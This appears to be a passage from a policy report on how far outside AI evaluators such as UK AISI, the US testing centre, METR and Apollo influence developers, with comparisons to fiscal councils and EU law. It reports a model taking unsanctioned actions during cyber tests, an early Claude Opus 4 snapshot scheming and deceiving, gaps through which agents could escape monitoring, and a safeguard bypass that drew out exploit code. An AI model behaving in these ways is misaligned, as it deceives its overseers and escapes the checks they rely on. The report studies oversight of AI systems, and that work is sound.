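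The pause lasted about two months, during which Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models. Even with full access, UK AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on them before their release. A legal right to see models would not have been enough in September, because the institute also needed a safe place to test them.

### What the mistake cost

An error like this threatens an AI evaluator more directly than a bad forecast threatens a fiscal council. Developers let UK AISI switch off their filters because they trust it, and they could refuse next time if they lost that trust. The closest parallel among fiscal councils is the leak that led the OBR's chair to resign.

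There is no direct evidence that the institute lost access because of the incident, although the timing suggests a possible link. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the incident report, and an earlier model in the same family had carried out most of the unsanctioned actions. But the American official gave a different reason for the later request, and OpenAI let the institute test Astra in the same week, even though one of OpenAI's models had also been involved.

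Other evaluators had made similar mistakes, which probably made UK AISI's less damaging. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) introduced the news with "It happened again." OpenAI described a case at Irregular, a private evaluator, where a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet and a model broke into a real website. Irregular paused its tests too. The comparison makes UK AISI look less unusual, but it also weakens any claim that models are safer with a government evaluator.

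Admitting the faults early probably also helped. Anthropic kept working with the institute, and the two published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test. Both sides had an interest in the result, since the institute could blame the model and Anthropic the test. The most useful account would therefore come from the outside review that UK AISI said in August it intended to arrange with METR, a non-profit evaluator.

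### Candour and dependence

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that developers will tell a technical partner more than they would a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making UK AISI an independent body at arm's length from ministers, but opposes giving it regulatory powers, arguing that they would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

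The institute's record gives this argument some support. Developers have given it models with their filters off and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and it has attacked the monitoring systems that companies use internally. A law might not have listed any of these, just as Spain's law did not list the progress report that its fiscal council later wanted answers about. Legal rights also do not guarantee cooperation, as Canada's budget officer found when asking departments for data.

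This arrangement makes the institute dependent on developers. An evaluator that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, and outsiders would not know if it left out a criticism. The Astra report is some evidence that the institute does not do this, because UK AISI published it four days after the news that OpenAI might have to withhold new models. But one report is not enough to be sure, and the institute may be more careful about findings that a developer asks it to keep private.

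In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and a public body disagree about safety. Action after a disagreement matters most for influence, and better access would not guarantee it, because a developer could give the institute every model on time and still release each one unchanged.

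Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UK AISI reduce this dependence by doing more work that does not require early access. It could, for example, help set the requirements for British testing firms or develop ways to trace what AI agents do. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, its free testing software. Such work would make the institute harder to sideline, but if it reduced pre-deployment testing, more faults would reach the public before anyone fixed them.

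The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. A right to see a model before release is separate from a power to block it, and the committee lists them as two gaps in British law. Parliament could grant the right to see models while keeping UK AISI advisory, as it did for the OBR when it guaranteed that body a chance to assess large budget measures. Developers might respond by handing over only what the law requires, and the institute would then lose some of its present access. That risk is probably worth taking to secure basic access to models sold in Britain, given how quickly the informal arrangement broke down in September.

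## The US testing centre's place in federal decisions

In June 2026 the US government restricted the release of new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its testing centre examined the models, but cabinet members and White House officials made the decisions. The centre's tests may have helped both companies get the restrictions lifted. There is no public evidence that its findings led to the restrictions.

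### Three names

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The latest name probably comes from that order.

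The centre now does much more than test models for dangerous abilities. NIST says the centre's tasks include assessing foreign models for hidden back doors, helping industry write voluntary standards, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The last task makes the centre partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests, which could weaken outsiders' trust in a favourable verdict.

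### A director for four days

In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's account, which is that it decided not to go ahead with the appointment while Burns was still being onboarded. The episode showed the centre's staff how easily the White House could remove a director, although it does not appear to have been a punishment for unwelcome advice, since neither account mentions a dispute over the centre's findings.

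Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the centre in late April. He resigned after about three months, according to The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting director. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, but it stayed open because Raman could step in, whereas a similar vacancy had shut Canada's budget office.

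Between these changes, the centre gained access to more models. On 5 May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may provide models with weakened or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that the centre had already renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements without saying why, but Transformer's sources said that testing continued.

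### A new order and fewer public reports

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the most important new testing work to agencies other than the centre. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified method for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process, but the order does not mention the centre.

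Even Commerce's place in this consultation was a late addition. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, compared the signed order with a May draft and found that the White House had added the Commerce Secretary to the list.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. It linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre already did.

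Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold the verdict.

The centre still published some assessments during the pause, so the Associated Press (AP) report in November that it had stopped publishing its research needs qualifying. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. That month the centre and UK AISI also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of another Chinese model.

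Reports on Chinese models can help American buyers choose, but they put no public pressure on American developers. Even these reports drew complaints about omissions. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had told it to study them. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, had already asked the White House in *CAISI Letter* to let the centre publish as much as possible, so the concern was not confined to the president's opponents.

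### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including those on Anthropic's staff, could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

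The technical finding behind the decision came from Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all those it tested could write the same code.

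The government also gave other reasons. In a letter obtained by Reuters, Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. These reasons are compatible with Amazon's finding, because a bypass is more worrying if a hostile state might use it and the developer seems slow to react.

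The centre seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer attributes the ban to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. It concludes that the centre's evaluations had little effect.

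Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). This fits Transformer's account but does not confirm it, because the centre is in the same department as Kessler's bureau and Lutnick could have consulted it without involving another agency.

During the ban, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls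 on 30 June, after 18 days.

If the centre already thought on 12 June that the old safeguards were strong, the government imposed the ban despite its own testers' view. But Anthropic does not say when the centre reached that judgement, and it may have done so only during the ban. The centre's favourable tests may have helped to end the restrictions. But according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based their withdrawal on an evaluation by Kessler's bureau of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. The bureau may have used the centre's results, but there is no public evidence that it did.

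The pause in publication makes it harder to tell whether the government acted with or against the centre's advice. The best public account of the centre's verdict comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a favourable verdict. A short statement from the centre, with the date of its tests and no details of the attack, would have answered the question.

Officials also had no agreed threshold for action. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

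- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. A scale like this would give an evaluator more influence if the government had committed to one beforehand, because officials would then have to explain a ban on a model with a low score. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes its case look minor, so someone else should set the thresholds.

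### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case is better evidence that the centre matters. In late June, the White House offices of Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios asked the company to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. A source said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it.

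A source told Axios that the centre carried out the additional tests (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model publicly two days later, and the source described this as a green light from the administration.

A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model and to whom. That was legally correct, since the June order rules out mandatory licences. But the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

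Transformer describes the centre as only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6. This conflicts less with the Axios report than it seems to, because the centre could have run the tests while other officials decided that testing was needed and judged when they had enough evidence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). If some of those changes fixed faults that the centre had found, the centre reached the second level of influence. Altman had reason to be polite about officials who could delay OpenAI's next model, and the company's system card lists no vulnerability found by the centre. However, he could have been polite without saying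 that OpenAI had made many changes.

The centre's tests do not appear to have lengthened the delay. Altman had told staff in a June memo that he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks" later, and the release came two weeks after news of the memo. The tests may have shortened the delay by giving nervous officials a reason to stop objecting. An evaluator also has influence when it helps a safe model reach the market sooner, although this is easy to overlook when counting only delays and cancellations.

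The centre's findings seem to have mattered most when officials with power over the release were waiting for them. This was similar to a regulator or public buyer committing to act on an imperfect finding, except that nobody had announced what result would be good enough. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5.6 passed or officials changed their minds. One possible reason for a change of mind was Sacks' public warning that restrictions on advanced models would undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, reported in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

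### A testing framework that remained secret

The June order was meant to replace such improvisation with a regular procedure. It gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.
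3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

None of this requires a developer to respond to the government's findings or explain a release that goes against them. The classified tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks might fall outside the framework. The centre can test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, so its work does not just duplicate the NSA's.

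On 3 August a White House official said the tests were final but did not immediately explain how the government would measure models or report the results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass them. Publishing the procedure, including who receives a bad result, how soon, and what the developer should do next, would carry little of that risk.

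### Moving closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In November two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

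Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to protect the industry. Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the AP report on ABC News. This second argument is plausible because the officials would report to the same White House offices that asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, so the centre's warnings would reach people who have shown they can change a release. Being an insider also helped the Dutch planning bureau when it needed unpublished data. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and the institute still publishes.

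But the centre may already have had some of this closeness when it was sidelined. A senior Commerce official told The Information that, about six months before the October report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it. If they accepted promptly, they were helping to run the centre during the Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions, but Transformer found it peripheral to those decisions. The invitation may not have meant much in practice, though, and a White House official can attend meetings that a NIST official cannot.

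Being closer to the White House could make the centre's private warnings more persuasive to the president's advisers, but customers and foreign governments may pay less attention to its public findings if they suspect the White House has edited them. Cairncross is a particular concern because he helped order the pause in publication. The case for the move would be stronger if the administration let the centre publish its findings unchanged, or if it had increased the centre's funding. In November the AP still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

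### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Transformer puts the centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. This combines $10 million from Congress with $5 million from a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. The AP wrote that the centre has about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, while Transformer wrote that the institute has almost six times as much money. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times the centre's annual allocation and 5.7 times its total with the loan. The AP's figure better reflects the centre's permanent funding, while Transformer's better reflects what the centre could spend in 2026.

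The centre's regular allocation is also a small share of its parent agency's budget. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations reminded Congress in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that it had given NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. The centre received $10 million of this. Twice that amount would still be less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget.

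### Comparing the two institutes

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | No statute sets out its tasks | No legal power to demand models |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million |
| Publication | Paused public reports in June, but published two on Chinese models in July | Publishes results on named American and Chinese models |
| Access | Voluntary agreements with at least five American developers | Voluntary; lost access for a reported 17 days in autumn 2026 |
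| Known effects on developers | OpenAI repaired two flaws in 2025; the centre tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release | OpenAI and Anthropic repaired safeguards; system cards list its findings |

UK AISI publishes results that let outsiders compare models. In spring 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5 solved an average of 71.4 per cent of its hardest hacking tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Digital Today. The gap is small, but customers and officials could see that Anthropic was not the only company with a model this capable at hacking.

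The British institute has had more visible effects on developers' safeguards than the American centre. A legal mandate cannot explain the difference, because neither body has a statutory right to test models. The British institute's larger budget, its freedom to publish, or the American centre's loss of two leaders in four months could each explain it. Because the two bodies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which factors mattered.

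The way outsiders measure influence also favours UK AISI, because they rarely hear of repairs that follow a private report.

The two cases are also connected. UK AISI lost access in September because the White House wanted American agencies to test new models first, and the same request may have improved the American centre's access. Developers also have more to fear from the US government than from the British one. After the export controls, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. A British institute with the same budget, staff and rules as CAISI could not have relied on the threat of an American export ban.

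Comparing the US centre before and after June would avoid the differences between countries, but any change in how developers treated its advice could have had several causes. In the seven weeks after Trump signed the order, the government told the centre to pause its reports, banned foreigners from using two leading models and asked OpenAI to delay a third, and the centre then lost its director.

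## Private evaluators hired or admitted by developers

A private evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer hires it or gives it access. In the two best-documented cases, the developer later made changes that matched the evaluator's findings. But Anthropic already knew about much of what Apollo Research found in an early version of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI was already changing the monitoring system that METR reviewed.

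### The terms of an evaluation

The developer decides whether to have an outside test and who runs it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member firms use such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each firm to judge when that is.

OpenAI published parts of its contracts with evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company offers all of them compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline. The compensation does not depend on the results. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and may publish non-commercial research based on their work only after OpenAI approves it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidential material and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit its review to those grounds.

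Whatever an evaluator learns by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. An evaluator that opposes a release can therefore tell OpenAI, but it needs permission to tell anyone else before OpenAI decides. A fiscal council, by contrast, can publish its objection before parliament votes. In one of the contract excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

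METR avoids some of these problems by taking no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations, including some from UK AISI, and refuses gifts from employees of leading AI developers. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* puts METR's funding commitments at about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. That is about seven times the US testing centre's yearly allocation, although donors may spread the money over several years. The companies METR assesses therefore have less power over its income than governments have over many fiscal councils' budgets. But these companies give METR access to their models and a significant amount of free use, and could withdraw both.

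Access often lasts only a few weeks. METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring took three weeks, as did a similar review at Anthropic. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to a closer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

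Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in the company's building and on its computers comes close to operational dependence, but unlike a contractor, it can leave without losing its income.

Confidentiality also hides much of private evaluators' influence. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know the details of an unreleased model, including which developer METR is working with. If a developer cancelled a release after such a test, the public might never learn that the test took place.

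### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a version saved during development. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally" because of how often it schemed and deceived in the tests. Anthropic published this advice in the system card when it released Opus 4 on 22 May.

Anthropic released a later version of the model than the snapshot Apollo tested. It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, a fault Anthropic had not yet addressed when Apollo ran its tests. It judged that the final version behaved roughly like other models already in use.

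Anthropic therefore followed the advice literally, in that it did not release that snapshot. It probably would not have released it anyway, since it wrote that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" its own observations, and developers routinely replace early snapshots with better ones. A company has an interest in claiming that it already knew about a problem, but one that cared only about appearances could have left Apollo's advice out of the card. Anthropic's account of the test gives no dates for either set of findings, so outsiders cannot tell who noticed the problem first or whether the advice changed the schedule.

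Apollo's advice had its clearest effect on the document. Fortune (2025) reported the advice two days after the release, so customers could learn that an outside tester had opposed an earlier version. This is the first level on the scale of influence.

The weak point is that Anthropic released the final version without any results from Apollo's tests on that version, relying instead on its own tests of similar situations. Anthropic also decided for itself that it had met Apollo's objection. A contributor to the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a strange choice not to hire Apollo again for the final version.

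There is also a technical reason to test twice. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* argues that an obvious fault can hide a subtler one, because testers may attribute everything they see to the fault they know about. Anthropic thought excessive obedience explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely". Once that fault was gone, Apollo could have used its existing tests to look for the remaining causes.

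Apollo's frankness does not seem to have stopped developers from using its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on Apollo's evaluation, so at least one other leading developer was still doing so more than a year later.

### METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally for signs that they are acting against its wishes. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a review of this system by two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them see internal code and documents and interview about a dozen of its staff. They found several ways in which an agent could have escaped monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the review began. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and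 training rewards the attempts that score well.)

OpenAI has since acted on both points. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that the company said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published a week after METR's account, states that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The order of events suggests a response to METR, but the connection is less clear over a longer timeline.

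| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | METR publishes a review that found new flaws in Anthropic's monitoring |
| 21 July | The review of OpenAI's monitoring begins |
| 11 August | The review ends; OpenAI's staff receive a 61-page internal report |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it is expanding its monitoring |
| 22 October | METR publishes its account of the review |
| 29 October | OpenAI states that it monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models |

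In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave other reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Rein and Kaufman also note that some changes were already in progress during their review, which did not assess them. OpenAI would therefore probably have extended its monitoring without METR, though the internal report may have influenced how far or how fast it did so.

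METR deserves more credit for the patches, which belong at the second level of influence. The flaws were new, so OpenAI probably fixed them because Rein and Kaufman pointed them out.

METR's March review of Anthropic showed publicly that a leading developer's monitoring could have gaps, but four months later OpenAI still left its reinforcement learning runs unmonitored. This gives a rough idea of how OpenAI acted without a review of its own. The published warning about a competitor was apparently not enough to change OpenAI's practice, which changed shortly after a security incident and a review of its own system.

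METR has not checked OpenAI's patches, just as Apollo did not test the final version of Opus 4. In both cases, the main evidence that the developer solved the problem is the developer's own statement.

OpenAI has at least once answered its evaluators point by point. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do with a modified version. Their feedback changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, a voluntary form of "comply or explain". However, the recommendations were about how to measure a risk, and a developer can more easily promise to explain those decisions than decisions about whether to release a model.

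### Releasing without an outside verdict

No developer is publicly known to have released a final model that a private evaluator had advised it to hold back. Unreported cases may exist, because an evaluator under a contract like OpenAI's would need the developer's permission to reveal one before release.

The nearest known cases involve skipped steps. In the months before May 2025, Google and OpenAI released models with their system cards late or missing, and Fortune reports that both companies faced criticism for it. When a card is missing, customers can't read about any tests, but someone outside the company may still have tested the model. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without UK AISI's usual test, which attracted press attention. None of these cases is known to have led to a fine, lost contract or forced delay.

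If a developer faces only some criticism for skipping a test, it may not face much more for ignoring the result. Deploying against the testers' advice would still give critics a stronger case than deploying an untested system. That gives a cautious developer a reason not to ask for a verdict, or to ask instead for a list of faults it can repair.

### Choosing one's own examiner

The most obvious conflict of interest is that paid evaluators want to be hired again. OpenAI's rule against paying by results prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator can still lose future work by writing an unfavourable one. METR takes no fee, so it has only the weaker incentive to protect its access, as UK AISI does.

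A developer's choice of evaluator can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest and the developer hides nothing. Suppose three evaluators use different tests, which have an 80, 60 and 30 per cent chance of detecting a serious fault. If an outsider picks one at random, the chance of finding the fault is about 57 per cent. If the developer picks the firm with the mildest record, the chance is 30 per cent. A developer that wants to find its own faults would pick the first firm and get 80 per cent. Random selection therefore raises the chance of finding the fault when the developer is careless or cynical, but lowers it when the developer is conscientious.

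Apollo's advice and METR's two monitoring reviews are evidence that evaluators chosen by developers do deliver unwelcome findings. But these findings reached the public, often with the developer's approval, so they cannot show how many others stayed private. METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence was published, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

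A dispute over one estimate shows the value and limits of this access. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was defensible, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Only someone with access could have pointed out how close the two descriptions were, but readers had to trust METR as well as Anthropic because the underlying evidence remained confidential.

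### A clearinghouse for evaluators

Demand for private evaluators will probably grow. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord in which they pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress stop leaving the choice to the companies. Its plan has four parts:

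1. A federal clearinghouse would oversee the firms that audit AI developers.
2. It would accredit auditors that met minimum standards, somewhat as draft US laws would license private verifiers.
3. Developers that joined would pay fees to finance the auditors, including new firms.
4. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit.

The Federation, a US think tank, compares this with crash tests, toy safety and company accounts. UK AISI is an exception to its claim that AI safety relies "entirely" on companies' own tests and vendors they select, because no company hires UK AISI, though it does need companies to give it access. The proposal's fourth part goes further than the rules for company accounts, which require listed companies to use an accredited auditor but let them choose which one. It is the most valuable part because an evaluator's next contract would no longer depend on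 its last report.

Joining would be optional, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out, and one that received a bad report could leave and stop paying fees. Governments and large companies could reduce this problem by buying only from developers that took part.

Another concern is the clearinghouse's independence. The Federation acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and offers private auditors under federal oversight as a way round this. But whoever controlled the clearinghouse could still influence which firms were accredited and which developers they examined. This concern is plausible, given that the White House removed the director of the US testing centre after four days.

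Accreditation may also be premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing and verification risks "putting the cart before the horse", because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR, which accreditation could help or hinder, but was writing in a personal capacity and about auditing in general. The objection is strong for loss of control but weaker for hacking, where evaluators already publish scores that outsiders can compare. A clearinghouse could begin with hacking and leave loss of control to open research, to avoid turning today's experimental methods into an official standard.

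Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes an alternative in which developers pool their money in an independently managed fund. The fund would define who qualifies as an assessor and which methods it accepts, and could update the methods as the technology changed. Independent management would also help with antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The fund would not need an act of Congress or depend on who controls the White House, but developers could abandon it at any time. The paper acknowledges that money is not enough without professional rules and checks, such as having a second person review each decision.

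Neither plan would have answered the question that Apollo's advice left open in 2025 unless it also required a test of the final model. A clearinghouse could include that requirement in every assignment, so that an auditor who objects to an early version also tests the version the developer intends to sell and publishes a short verdict before the release date.

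## What AI laws require developers to do with outside findings

None of the main AI laws requires a developer to publish an outside evaluator's objection and answer it before releasing a model. The EU comes closest, with a code of practice whose signatories promise, with two exceptions, to bring in outside evaluators and to tell the regulator how their findings affected the decision to release. California and New York require large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators but do not require them to use any.

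| Law | Must a developer admit an outside evaluator? | Must it publish the findings? | Must it answer them? | Who can act if it doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission demands access | No | It must carry out measures the Commission requests | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | Usually | Only a summary of its own report | Yes, but to the regulator and not the public | The Commission, using the Act |
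| California's SB 53 | No | A summary of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | No | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Much the same as in California | No | The state's attorney general |

### The Commission's powers

The EU AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* pages set out three powers, which it exercises through its AI Office:

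1. It can request documents and information from a developer.
2. It can evaluate a model, either because the documents don't settle whether the developer complies or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It may appoint outside experts to do this.
3. It can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it.

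The Commission can fine a developer that refuses one of these requests. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". An outside expert's report can therefore give the Commission grounds for an order that the expert has no power to issue.

The experts also get better access than any voluntary evaluator can count on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and every level of access the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so the company cannot see what the testers try.

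The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, but only if there is both a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. An alarming test result may therefore not be enough if the developer has followed the rules. Fines take longer because a developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had supported giving the AI Office's safety unit a staff of 100.

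### Alerts from the scientific panel

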